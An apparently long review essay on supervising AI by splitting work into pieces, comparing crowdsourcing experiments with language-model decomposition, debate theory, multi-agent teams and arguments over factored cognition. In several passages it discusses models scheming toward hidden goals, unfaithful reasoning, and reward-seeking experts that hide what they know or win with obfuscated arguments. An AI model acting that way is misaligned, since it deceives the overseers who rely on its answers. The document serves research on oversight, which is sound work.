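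They also proved that an honest Alice can win if she can answer all her own subclaims correctly and her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find it effective, the claim that most studies favour it fails only if at least a quarter of the favourable ones are flawed. If a random quarter were always flawed, each favourable study would have a 1 in 4 chance of being flawed and the claim would always fail, so ρ is 4. A proof that needs all of its 30 steps is much more fragile. If one random step were always wrong, each step would have a 1 in 30 chance of being wrong and the proof would always fail, so ρ is 30.

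Alice could make each split more stable by repeatedly cutting the proof in half, which gives a ρ of only 2. But an honest Alice is guaranteed a reward of only 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ in a debate with d levels. A proof with a million steps needs about 20 levels, so her guaranteed reward would be around one two-millionth of a point, while the last round alone can be worth a whole point. It would be very hard to train a model on a difference that small. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore expect the protocol to take less work than writing out the full argument when the argument is very stable.

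The protocol protects the judge from obfuscation by rejecting unstable arguments, but it doesn't distinguish honest ones from dishonest ones. A long mathematical proof could therefore lose even if it is correct. The protocol is better suited to questions with many separate pieces of evidence, such as the drug studies.

The theory is also recent. Three new co-authors found an error in how the first version of the main theorem defined stability, and corrected it in a revision dated July 2026. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* has since extended the theory by studying stability under the name fractional block sensitivity. The language model experiments that paper cites date from 2023 and 2024, before prover-estimator debate existed, so they don't test whether models would learn to play it as the theorems predict.

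Even when an answer is stable, we still need to know how the errors are related. If there were hundreds of favourable drug studies, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being flawed, the majority would almost certainly survive. But if the flaws came in groups, perhaps because many studies used the same faulty test, the majority could disappear up to 40 per cent of the time, even with the same error rate per study.

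## Language models in the workers' place

Many of the problems with crowdsourcing came from hiring strangers for small fees. Workers left after a few minutes, skipped unpaid reading, and had to be paid for every extra vote. Language models have few of these limits, and since 2021 researchers have used them to rebuild several crowdsourcing methods. If a problem persists with models, splitting the task is probably the cause.

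### Supervising summaries of unread books

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could train a model to summarise novels they had not read. The OpenAI researchers meant this as an experiment in scalable oversight and took the idea of splitting the work from proposals such as iterated amplification.

Their model, a version of GPT-3, could take in only about 1,500 words at a time, while the books averaged more than 100,000. Software therefore cut each book into short sections for the model to summarise. The model then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. Each step shortened the text by a factor of roughly five to ten. The software also gave the model as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit, to supply some context.

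The researchers trained the model on the choices of human raters, who compared pairs of summaries of the same input. The raters judged each summary only against that input, which was itself a set of summaries at every level above the bottom. Getting each example from someone who had read the entire book would have cost more than fifty times as much.

Splitting up the book also limited what raters could catch. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear the request is for a dance, but the model had only the passage and wrote "her hand in marriage". A rater one level up would see a summary that mentions a proposal, and would have to accept a new summary that repeated it.

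For the final test, two people read each of forty popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries, and rated the other summaries out of seven. More than 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored six and more than 15 per cent scored five, but on average the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries from any individual step, because errors accumulated from one step to the next.

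Many of the summaries read like lists of events. One model's best-rated summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* introduces a woman called Laura who has breast cancer, then moves straight to American policy in the Middle East. Summaries could also lose material that was spread thinly across a book, such as small details that together show a character's growing resentment but are each too minor for a chapter summary. Ought's judges had the same difficulty with film reviews whose tone was spread over a whole paragraph.

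Current models can read a whole novel at once, so they no longer need it split into parts, but a human rater with only an hour still does. The tree of summaries also helps the rater check individual facts by tracing them down through the levels to the original passage.

### The price of separate questions

Two years later, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), a group based mainly at Anthropic, measured how a model's accuracy changes when every subquestion has to stand alone. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, they gave 1,200 multiple-choice questions to a relative of Claude 1.3. They wanted to know whether the model's written reasoning was faithful, meaning that it reflected how the model reached its answer. An overseer learns little from checking reasoning that is unfaithful.

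The experiments compared three methods. In chain of thought, the model writes out its steps and then answers. In chain-of-thought decomposition, it writes subquestions and answers them in a single response. In factored decomposition, it answers each subquestion in a separate call that omits the original question. For instance, to find out whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model writes subquestions about when each band formed, gets 1996 and 2004 from separate calls, and answers yes.

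| | Chain of thought | Subquestions answered together | Subquestions answered separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after researchers inserted a mistake in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer (percentage points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Writing subquestions lowered accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, but answering them separately lowered it by another 3.8. The second drop is close to a direct measurement of the accuracy lost by making subtasks self-contained, though the two methods differ in a few other ways. Some subquestions made no sense without the original question, even though the researchers had chosen the prompt's examples partly to prevent this. When a call couldn't answer a subquestion, the model sometimes sent the same one again instead of rewriting it.

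Separate subquestions helped most with questions that combine several facts. On one set of these, the model's accuracy was 77.0 per cent when it answered directly after seeing some examples and 83.0 per cent when it used separate subquestions. On elementary science questions, separate subquestions lowered accuracy from 88.0 to 85.7 per cent.

The separation also helped when the user suggested a wrong answer. Accuracy fell much less, probably because the calls that answered the subquestions did not include the suggestion. Withholding context from a worker can therefore remove misleading information as well as useful information.

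The results from inserting mistakes are harder to interpret. If a mistake in the reasoning changes the answer, the answer depends on the written steps, so an overseer has good reason to check them. But one wrong subanswer is then also more likely to spoil the result. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also note that nobody can observe the model's true reasoning, so all their measures of faithfulness are indirect.

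### Finding the step that fails

*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ought designed splits for Elicit, its research tool. A developer starts with a simple split, runs it on papers for which the right answers are known, and checks the model calls to find the step that went wrong. The developer then improves that step, often by splitting it further, and tries again. Little refined his form-copying workflow in much the same way, but he had to hire people for every trial.

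One task was to say whether a medical trial had used a placebo. In the original version, a program picked the most relevant paragraph and text-davinci-002 answered from it. This was right for 71 per cent of 48 trials. In all 14 errors, the system missed a placebo, and the program had not picked the paragraph that mentioned it most clearly. The developers then asked the model about every paragraph and combined the answers, which raised accuracy to 98 per cent. On the harder task of describing the placebo, accuracy rose from 25 to 65 per cent of 20 trials once the model could use several relevant paragraphs together.

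This remedy works because a paragraph that mentions a placebo usually makes sense on its own. It might not have worked on the terrorist mystery, where the key report made sense only when read with another report.

The developers had also written a split that copied how they read papers themselves, by listing the groups in a trial and asking whether any had received a placebo, but it contributed almost nothing. A simple search for words such as "placebo" answered the yes-or-no question correctly 94 per cent of the time, though it described only 10 per cent of the placebos correctly. A split can therefore be much less useful than it looks, and even a successful one may do little better than a keyword search.

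Accuracy rose from 53 to 70 per cent on a less tidy task, reporting how well participants in each group had stuck to their treatment. The original system reached 77 per cent when the developers gave it the right passages, so most of the possible gain came from finding the evidence.

A model can also answer every subquestion correctly and still get the combined question wrong. Reppert and colleagues cite research in which this happened with about 40 per cent of combined questions.

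### Claims cut out of their text

Automated fact-checkers often split a long answer into single claims and check each against a source. This makes the work manageable, but a claim can change meaning when software removes it from the surrounding text. Suppose an answer contains the sentences "The vaccine worked well in adults. In infants, it had no effect." If the software shortens the second sentence to "The vaccine had no effect", a correct statement becomes false. If it instead extracts "It had no effect in infants", a checker can't verify the claim without knowing that "it" refers to the vaccine.

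The obvious remedy is to rewrite each piece so it can stand alone. Ought added such a step, called decontextualising, to its system for reading medical trials. Accuracy at listing the experiments in a paper rose from 55 to 65 per cent. But accuracy fell from 78 to 75 per cent at listing the groups in each trial, and from 61 to 54 per cent on how well participants stuck to their treatment. The samples were small. The gain was five papers out of 50, and the larger loss was nine or ten answers out of 135. Ought was also extracting information from papers instead of checking claims in an answer, so this is only indirect evidence about fact-checking.

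The question about treatment shows why rewriting is difficult. A sentence might report that twelve people dropped out but not which group they were in, and Ought's original program often picked paragraphs about the wrong group. To rewrite such a sentence, a model must first work out which group it describes, which may take as much reading as checking the claim. If the model chooses the wrong group, the rewritten sentence will be false, even though it is clear and can be understood on its own.

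Adding context to a claim also adds details that could be wrong. "The vaccine had no effect on infants in the 2019 trial" is false if the trial took place in 2018, even if the main point is right. A fact-checker that rejects an answer if any claim in it is false, as Ought's weakest-link rule does, would then reject the whole answer because of the wrong date.

### Crowd workflows rebuilt with models

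In *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues (2023) rebuilt three crowd workflows with gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model. The first was Soylent's Find-Fix-Verify. The second, Cascade, sorts a list of items into a tree of categories. The third, Mechanical Novel, improves a short story by repeatedly collecting suggestions, voting on them and rewriting scenes. The researchers compared each workflow with a single prompt to the same model.

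| | Sorting items | Shortening text | Writing a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average model calls | 18,898 | 127 | 2,398 |
| Average time, workflow | 44 minutes | 105 seconds | 24 minutes |
| Average time, single prompt | 24 seconds | 9 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Main gain | No items left out or invented | Closer to the requested length when the cut was small | More original stories |
| Main weakness | Little change in how accurately it placed items | Abrupt transitions | Repeated information |

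Sorting improved because of the workflow's structure. With a single prompt, 84 per cent of the results left out at least one item, and the model invented 51 items across 129 attempts. In the workflow, software put every item through each step, so none could go missing.

The crowd experiments had similar weaknesses. Separate calls edited separate parts of a text, so the parts didn't always fit together, as in Soylent's sentence about a computer key. Three stories revealed the same information more than once. When 200 crowd workers compared the stories, they judged the workflow's more original by 137 votes to 63. The overall vote was 112 to 88, which could be chance, and the vote on coherence was nearly even.

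All three workflows needed changes before models could do the work. Models in 2023 needed smaller pieces than people did. Cascade's human workers had suggested categories for eight items at a time, but the model tended to lump several items together, so the researchers gave it one at a time. They also split Soylent's steps into separate prompts for editing, merging and deleting. The model sometimes picked phrases that weren't in the text or altered quotations, so they added software checks for both errors.

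It was also harder to get varied ideas from the model than from crowd workers, whose ideas differ without any effort by the designer. The model kept making generic suggestions, such as adding more detail to the story. When the researchers gave it a list of earlier suggestions and banned them, the new ones seemed to resemble the earlier ones even more. Eventually they had the model check each suggestion and discard the repetitive or unsuitable ones, which removed nearly half.

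In the class assignment that produced the Turkomatic copy, Wu, Zhu and colleagues found that success varied with the skills a subtask needed and with how well the student understood the model's abilities. They also found that the models of the time needed more explicit instructions than crowd workers, who can often guess what a slightly vague request means.

Newer models can handle longer texts and more complicated instructions, so some of these changes may no longer be needed. Better models won't necessarily remove the abrupt transitions, though, because each call still has no access to the others' edits.

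### One agent or several

More recent experiments give models tools and let them act for many steps. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on six kinds of task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each team had the same total number of steps as a single agent, so each member had fewer.

The teams worked in four ways. Some had a coordinator who divided up and checked the work, some discussed the task as equals, and some combined the two. In the fourth kind, independent teams, the agents worked alone and software joined their answers without comparing them.

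The changes in the table are relative to a single agent. On financial analysis, for example, the success rate rose from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent, a gain of 80.8 per cent.

| Task | Highest result reported for a team | Lowest result reported for a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
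| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The results for software and command-line tasks come from only 20 problems per combination of model and team, so the smaller differences there may be noise. The contrast between finance and Minecraft is too large to dismiss as noise.

Financial questions often need evidence from several sources, such as news reports and company filings. A single agent searched them one after another and often didn't get far enough, while a team could search them at the same time. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting it. A team had one agent look up the recipe, another check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third do the crafting. Only the third did anything useful, and messages between the agents used up steps.

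Independent teams did worst on at least four of the six tasks. Their answers are joined without being compared, so contradictions remain. Kim, Gu and colleagues estimate that independent teams amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with a coordinator. These figures measure extra work caused by coordination failures, which the researchers inferred from the agents' logs. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

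Agents in a team can also lose track of each other. Kim, Gu and colleagues cite earlier research in which the agents' understandings of the situation overlapped by only 34 per cent after ten interactions. Relay's players faced a similar problem, although only one person worked at a time. When several agents act at once, the situation can change while each still relies on an old description.

Teams tended to help less, or do harm, once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. The pattern is loose. For example, one kind of team did slightly better than single agents on the office tasks, even though single agents already succeeded at 62.9 per cent of them. The researchers' statistical model explains only about 37 per cent of the variation in results, though it picked the best arrangement for 87 per cent of the cases held back for testing.

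The strongest models in the experiment, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now more than a year old. If the pattern holds, newer models will gain less from working in teams because they can do more alone. People might still split the models' work to make it easier to check, but the results could be worse.

### Giving people the subtasks that models find hard

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested whether people and a model could share the subtasks of a question. GPT-5-mini split each question into subtasks, answered them and rated its confidence in each answer. People recruited online answered the subtasks where its confidence was below 80 per cent, and the model combined all the answers into one. Questions averaged about nine subtasks, and a fifth of all subtasks went to people.

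The researchers tried this on 191 questions the model had been least confident about. They used some for tuning and tested the method on the other 122.

| Task | Reported change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Questions about long texts (QuALITY) | +25 |
| Expert-level exam questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | +18 |
| Finding facts with web search (FACTS Search) | +10 |
| Detecting deception (three datasets) | 0 |
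| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | −41.7 |

These figures rest on very few questions. The least-confident tenth of GPQA Diamond, for example, has only about 15 questions, and the researchers set aside some of those too. The gains are also weak evidence of what the people contributed. On the questions about long texts, people received only one in every 200 subtasks, so the improvement there probably came almost entirely from the model.

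The failure on deception is more informative because the researchers could see what had gone wrong. People were supposed to judge whether an AI system was behaving suspiciously in a conversation, but GPT-5-mini created subtasks only about the conversation's topic, such as gardening advice. As in the bridge example, people could answer every question correctly without helping to detect suspicious behaviour.

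Splitting the task may also have wasted something people were good at. On one of the deception datasets, a majority vote of people who saw the whole question was right 83.3 per cent of the time, compared with 81.7 per cent for the model. The people tended to notice signs of social manipulation, while the model was better at spotting technical threats.

Across the full test set, the best combination that included this method reached 69.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 68.9 per cent for the model alone. The study was much too small to show whether this difference was real. Its participants were not experts, which probably mattered for graduate-level science.

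### Model workers and crowd workers compared

| | Crowd workers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | Minutes per person, plus waiting for someone to accept the task | As many calls as the budget allows, usually without waiting |
| Memory | None of the larger task, and little time to read a record of it | None between separate calls, but software can supply the full record |
| Consistency | Skill and effort vary from person to person | Effort varies less, but small changes in wording can change the result |
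| Cost of reading context | Reading can take up a worker's whole turn | Reading is fast, but long prompts can still cause confusion |
| Independence of errors | Partial, and lower if workers use the same model | Low, even for models from different developers |

The clearest advantage of models is speed. The rebuilt version of Soylent took less than two minutes on average, while the original crowds took between 44 minutes and about eight hours. This makes it practical to ask about every paragraph of a paper, or to rerun a workflow after changing one step, but it doesn't shorten the time a human overseer needs to read the results.

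With language models, the designer can choose what each agent remembers, whereas most forgetting in crowds was unavoidable. Software can give a new agent the complete record, as it did in Liu's games. Radhakrishnan and colleagues instead withheld the record to keep a user's suggestion from influencing the answers.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues recommend giving each call the least context that still keeps the pieces coherent, because extra instructions can be confusing. An agent with a fixed budget also has less left for the task after reading other agents' messages. Still, reading limits models much less than it limits people, and most of the context that models lacked in these experiments was missing because of how someone had designed the split.

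Consistency helps workflow designers, since a fix that works in one trial will probably work in the next. It can also hide problems, because a model that misunderstands an instruction may do so in every call, whereas at least a few members of a crowd will probably read it differently. Voting then adds little, and Kohli's panel suggests that models share more of their errors than people do.

Comparing one model with one worker can miss the advantage crowds get from combining several people's labels. Earlier studies found that GPT-4 labelled data more accurately than Mechanical Turk workers, but *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024) describes criticism that they focused more on individual workers' performance than on the whole process, which normally includes combining labels.

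People make errors independently of a model only if they work without it. When Xu and colleagues showed participants the model's two most likely answers, people mostly adopted its correct answers and seldom corrected its mistakes. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had got right. It rose by 5.3 points on questions the model had got wrong, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

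A requester may not know that this is happening. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), researchers used a program that detects AI-written text to examine Mechanical Turk workers' summaries of medical abstracts. They concluded that machines were already producing much of the text that requesters thought people were writing. An overseer who hires a crowd to check a model's output could therefore be paying workers who have the same model do the checking.

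## How far the crowd results carry over to supervising AI

Crowds made many mistakes on divided work, and language models have repeated some of them. People who know this evidence disagree about how much it matters for supervising AI by splitting up the work. Some think ordinary office life had already shown that this approach is hopeless. Others think strangers earning a few cents a task, or volunteers with ten minutes to spare, are too unlike the proposed AI systems for the results to settle anything.

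### The case from ordinary work

One critic of factored cognition argued in a 2022 post that nobody needed an experiment to learn how badly people divide up thinking work, because anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen employees has seen it. The critic called the post a rant meant to convey intuitions rather than a considered opinion.

An engineer who shared this view said that ten people can design a better device than any one of them could alone, but they have to explain things to each other constantly, until they all understand much of the project. The best answer to a problem with a laser may be a different algorithm, and a problem with a chip may be best solved by realising that the customer needs something slightly different. Somebody has to know about both sides to see the connection. The engineer predicted that the project would collapse if a hundred people replaced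 the ten and each spent a tenth of the time.

Defenders point out that large companies keep hiring, which they wouldn't do if extra people added nothing. But employees stay for years, and a few of them usually understand most of the product. The question in factored cognition is whether a group can succeed when nobody does a large share of the work.

The critic also gave the example of a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve but relies on a lawyer, who doesn't know the business, for legal knowledge. An owner with legal training would usually end up with a better contract than the two of them together, even though people have had centuries and a strong financial incentive to close the gap. In a similar test that AI researchers call "sandwiching", people without expertise work with a knowledgeable model and try to match an expert.

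The contract example shows that explaining what you want is difficult, which fits Salehi and colleagues' finding that strangers matched a writer's content but not the style. But an overseer may need less than the owner, who wants the best possible contract. The overseer mainly has to tell an acceptable contract from a harmful one, and a second lawyer who looks for harmful clauses could help with that without knowing everything about the business.

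The critic cited Relay as experimental evidence, misremembering its ten-minute turns as lasting about five. The larger problem is that some optimists had expected the same result. Before anyone had played, one researcher who was hopeful about HCH predicted that a relay would need more than fifty times as long as one person on a particularly hard problem, which came to over 250 hours, or 1,500 players. The same researcher thought 45-minute problems more promising, but suspected that somebody might solve one by ignoring the notes. If both optimists and pessimists expected Relay to struggle, its struggles give little reason to switch from one view to the other.

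The critic's most important argument, which doesn't depend on Relay, is that a scheme based on splitting up work has to split every subproblem. Some work splits well, as assembly lines show, but a single subproblem that people can't divide without missing something crucial could ruin the result.

The danger depends on whether anyone notices that a piece won't split. A worker who notices can say so, and the overseer can give the piece to someone with more time or decline to rely on the answer. This makes the scheme less useful but not less safe. The dangerous pieces are those that workers divide confidently but wrongly, for example by splitting up a bridge inspection without including the effects of wind.

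### Shared goals and free labour

HCH lacks two of the things that make companies inefficient. Everyone in it is a copy of the same person, so they don't have competing interests as employees do. The idealised tree can also include any number of good coordinators, who are expensive for companies. One defender noted that economists' models of the firm depend on people wanting different things. Without that assumption, most of the inefficiency disappears from the models, along with the reason for having large hierarchical firms.

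Conflicting interests explain some of the crowd failures. Soylent's lazy proofreader wanted the fee for as little work as possible, and Turkomatic's plans stalled when nobody would take an unattractive job. Neither problem should carry over to HCH. But conflicting interests don't explain the failures in Relay, where volunteers wanted the next player to succeed. Nor do they explain why workers on the terrorist mystery discarded the key report. Those workers had no reason to hide it, and discarded it because they didn't know about the alias.

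The critic replied that even people who share a goal find it hard to work out whose contribution mattered (the problem of credit assignment) or how much of a burden a request will place on someone else. The critic added that startups of about twenty people who got on well still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

In one small example from early in the pandemic, housemates spent hours each week negotiating which activities were safe enough. Then they agreed that people could do what they liked if they paid the house a dollar per "microcovid", a one-in-a-million chance of catching Covid. They had trusted each other all along, but this still greatly reduced the negotiating, because each person could tell from the price how much an outing would burden the others without discussing it every time.

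The defender's answer was that slow, detailed work matters less when labour is free. In the terrorist mystery, models could easily read all 455 groups of three among the fifteen reports. But a thousand reports would give 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. If even one innocent group in a thousand looked suspicious, workers would raise about 166,000 false alarms for somebody to sort through. Free labour can recover some lost context, but the work needed for a thorough search grows very quickly with the number of documents that have to be read together.

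Another suggestion was to devote 90 or even 99 per cent of the tree's effort to designing procedures, training workers and checking their work, a share no company could afford. The critic doubted that this would be enough. If companies mainly lacked coordinators, they would presumably spend far more on them, although managers may avoid hiring people who would compete with them for influence. The tree would also have to invent these procedures itself, which the critic thought was about as hard as the alignment problem the procedures were meant to solve.

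### Messages that spread by being persuasive

A large tree might also fail in a way that small crowds would not reveal. Suppose someone near the bottom ignores the question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to hear a certain argument. If the argument is persuasive enough, each person above them passes it on. This can happen even if everyone is honest, because people choose what to pass on and can be persuaded by a false argument.

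To see why depth matters, suppose everyone asks two subquestions, so that a tree with twenty levels has about a million people at the bottom. If one in 100,000 of them writes such a message, there will be about ten. If each person on the way up has a 50 per cent chance of passing a message on, any one message has about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the final answer. If a message is so compelling that 95 per cent of people would pass it on, that chance rises to 36 per cent, so the tree filters out ordinary nonsense but can let through the most persuasive kind.

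Using copies of one person removes office politics but may make this problem worse, because an argument that persuades one Hugh will probably persuade the others. Extra Hughs therefore add little protection, much as extra votes add little when voters share a misconception.

None of the crowd experiments used a tree deep enough to test this. The closest evidence comes from chains, in which plausible mistakes survived many handovers. TurKit reports this for a blurred passage that workers misread as an offer of help, and Liu saw it in the notes AI agents left for each other. One proposed remedy is to let people in the tree run experiments to test claims before passing them on. The critic said this would make the scheme much more promising, but it helps only with claims that an experiment can settle.

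### People as stand-ins for models

Some defenders think human institutions are the wrong comparison, and that someone who started from computer programs, which pass work to subroutines all the time, would have different intuitions about splitting tasks. The critic replied that HCH and its relatives are built from models trained to imitate people, so human weaknesses are a reasonable starting point.

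Iterated amplification complicates this because the workers improve with every round. With two subquestions per person, a hundred rounds would approximate a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ workers, far larger than any bureaucracy. The critic pointed out that bureaucracies tend to get worse as they grow, so anyone who expects an enormous one to work better needs to explain why.

Researchers no longer have to rely entirely on analogy, because they can measure how teams of models perform. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that teams of models did much better than single agents on financial analysis and much worse in Minecraft. The agents had no careers to protect or wages to maximise, so conflicting interests can't fully explain failures of coordination.

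Models do have one clear advantage as members of an organisation, which is that a developer can prepare one model to follow an elaborate procedure and then copy it. A company has to train each employee, so its costs rise with the number of staff. With the same budget, a tree of models could therefore follow a much more sophisticated procedure than a crowd could.

### A hired stranger, a lookup table or a manual

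How much preparation matters depends on who the person in HCH is supposed to be. One possibility is Bob, a Mechanical Turk worker who spends only a short time on each question. People who find this version reassuring can point out that Bob means well, reasons like a human, and writes messages in ordinary language that others can inspect.

At the other extreme, a lookup table replaces the person in the tree. A team of safety researchers has written the table in advance, listing 100 million possible questions, the subquestions to ask for each, and simple code for combining the answers. The table's safety depends entirely on how well the team designed and tested these rules.

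The overseer's manual lies between these extremes. The team writes a guide to splitting questions, trains Bob to follow it, and studies many people like Bob until it knows what they will do. The team uses Bob because the full table would be too long to write. Similarly, nobody could list the German translation of every ten-word English sentence, but a trained translator can produce any of them on request.

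Turkomatic and Relay tested people much like the hired stranger, who had to invent a method in minutes and mostly had little practice. Their poor results are weak evidence that a trained worker with a tested manual would also do poorly. Soylent is a better guide to what a manual could do, because it settled on its three stages after dozens of experiments. However, its workers only had to edit text.

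Training, however, weakens part of HCH's appeal, which was that a sensible person at every step could deal with problems nobody had foreseen. If Bob only applies the rules, the researchers must again foresee every serious error themselves. They could add safeguards to the table, such as misspelled versions of each question and a thousand sanity checks. Bob could also catch some mistakes that a table would miss, such as a typo that changes a question's meaning. But if he sees only short messages, he has little chance of noticing anything subtler.

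No crowd experiment compared trained workers who had a manual with untrained workers who didn't. Turkomatic's five experts needed far less help than its ordinary workers, which is encouraging, but the two groups differed in too many other ways for the comparison to show what training would add.

### What Christiano hoped to learn from Ought

The case for Ought's later experiments did not depend on crowds being efficient. In his July 2019 post *Ought*, Christiano described the problem as one of delegation. Someone wants to reward experts for difficult work but can't tell good work from bad. The question is whether that person could split the evaluation into smaller pieces, delegate those to other experts, and use the same method to reward good work on the pieces.

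Christiano, who donated to Ought and sat on its board, thought this mattered because developers train models to score well on something measurable. Even if the training goes as intended, the model will behave like an expert who is paid according to that measure. If the measure rewards answers that only look good, such an expert has no reason to reveal what they know. Researchers can therefore use human experts to test whether a way of rewarding answers encourages honesty. This comparison is narrower than the one between companies and HCH because the people only have to resemble models in pursuing a reward.

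Ought limited how much its judges could read, and Christiano called this limit artificial. It was a warm-up for cases where an expert's knowledge would take too long to explain to any one judge.

The experiment would fail if a malicious expert could get a bad answer to the top-level question accepted, even though judges could keep asking subquestions. Because this warm-up was easier than supervising AI, a clear failure would have been evidence against the whole approach. Success would have been weaker evidence for it, since an AI system might find deceptions that no participant thought of.

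In 2019, the critic asked Christiano what would happen if Ought's experiments failed. By the critic's account, the fallback was to return to more foundational research, and the critic thought Christiano had largely done so by 2022. But Ought never got as clear a failure as the design allowed, because its staff often couldn't tell whether decomposition or their choice of task was to blame.

### Failing to find an answer and failing to check one

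People in the Relay, Turkomatic and terrorist mystery experiments all had to produce something. An overseer who already has an AI system's answer doesn't have to produce one, so the failures in those experiments may seem irrelevant to oversight.

Some checking involves producing something, though, because somebody has to think of the questions. When GPT-5-mini split up the task of detecting deception, it wrote subquestions about gardening and none about suspicious behaviour. Turkomatic's workers made the same kind of planning mistake, and in this case it spoiled a check. An overseer who has to decide what to look for should therefore expect the planning problems that the crowds had.

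In a claim tree or a debate, whoever defends or attacks the answer decides how to split it up, so poor planning by the judges matters less. The relevant failures there are the gaps that Ought's judges overlooked and the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano's debaters couldn't refute.

Failure to solve a problem is also easier to see than failure to catch an error. Everyone knew which problems Relay left unsolved, but a false claim that passes a check looks exactly like a true one. An overseer can tolerate a method that often produces nothing, though it wastes some time and money. A check that lets errors through unnoticed may be worse than no check, because people will rely on it.

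### Pieces that still need judgement

Bowkis and colleagues argue that splitting up a task makes it easier to check as long as people can judge each piece more reliably than the whole, even if some pieces are still hard. They consider it an open question how often this is true of AI safety research.

Their example is a plan in which AI agents do much of this research and then assemble an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming (secretly pursuing a hidden goal). One piece of the assessment might be to judge how much an experiment on a model that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave reveals about a different model. Experts may still disagree about this question after it has been split off from the rest of the assessment. Bowkis and colleagues point out that debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling all rely on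 a single person being able to give a clear and correct judgement on each piece.

Splitting an argument into pieces that are easier to judge may not make the final verdict more accurate if there are many pieces. Suppose a judge who considers an entire argument gets the verdict right 53 per cent of the time, whether the argument is sound or flawed. Splitting it raises accuracy to 77 per cent on each piece, and the argument passes only if every piece does. The table is based on the assumptions that errors are independent, that a flawed argument has exactly one bad piece, and that half of all arguments are sound.

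| | Judged whole | Five pieces | Ten pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound arguments accepted | 53% | 27% | 7% |
| Flawed arguments accepted | 47% | 8% | 2% |
| Verdicts that are right | 53% | 59% | 53% |

With five pieces, the judge accepts far fewer flawed arguments but also rejects most of the sound ones. With ten, overall accuracy is the same as when the judge assesses the whole argument, even though each piece is much easier to judge. Ought's claim trees had the same weakness. Whether splitting helps therefore depends on how much easier the pieces are to judge, how many there are, and whether the overseer cares more about rejecting flawed arguments or accepting sound ones.

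Combining the pieces requires judgement too. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each suggest a new model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the risk looks very low. But they may all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and if that theory is wrong, all ten conclusions lose their support.

The difference can be large. Suppose the chance of scheming is 50 per cent before anyone reads the papers, and each paper halves the odds. Ten independent papers would reduce the chance to about 0.1 per cent. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that the shared theory is wrong and the papers are worthless, the chance of scheming is about 5 per cent, or about fifty times higher. A judge who checked each paper separately could be right about all ten and still miss the risk from their shared theory.

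An AI agent could select a few key papers for people to study closely, but people would then have to trust its selection. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent produce a few new studies that capture what the larger body of research found. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and the accuracy of its predictions would show how much the new studies had captured. People would have less to read, but this method might not expose a false theory behind the original papers, because the new studies would score well for agreeing with those papers.

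Most sciences can correct such mistakes over time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until later experiments and theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on this, because an overoptimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

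### How well people and models judge research ideas

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how reliably people make this kind of judgement. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from one to five. Four of them scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

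Before discussion, the researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53 per cent of the time, barely more than chance. Discussion didn't help overall. Agreement afterwards was 49 per cent, though it was 68 per cent for judgements that a researcher felt strongly confident about. It rose to 83 per cent when that researcher had also scored the proposals at least two points apart, but only 18 pairs met both conditions.

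For the final test, Baig and colleagues therefore kept 92 pairs on which one researcher had been strongly confident and had given scores at least two points apart. They estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with that researcher's choice 77 per cent of the time. This estimate applies to comparisons that the researcher found clear, and an overseer can't usually limit the work to such cases.

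The recorded discussions reveal why the researchers disagreed.

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far proposals answered the question | 5% |
| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
| They had different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% |
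| They weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently | 21% |
| Other | 19% |

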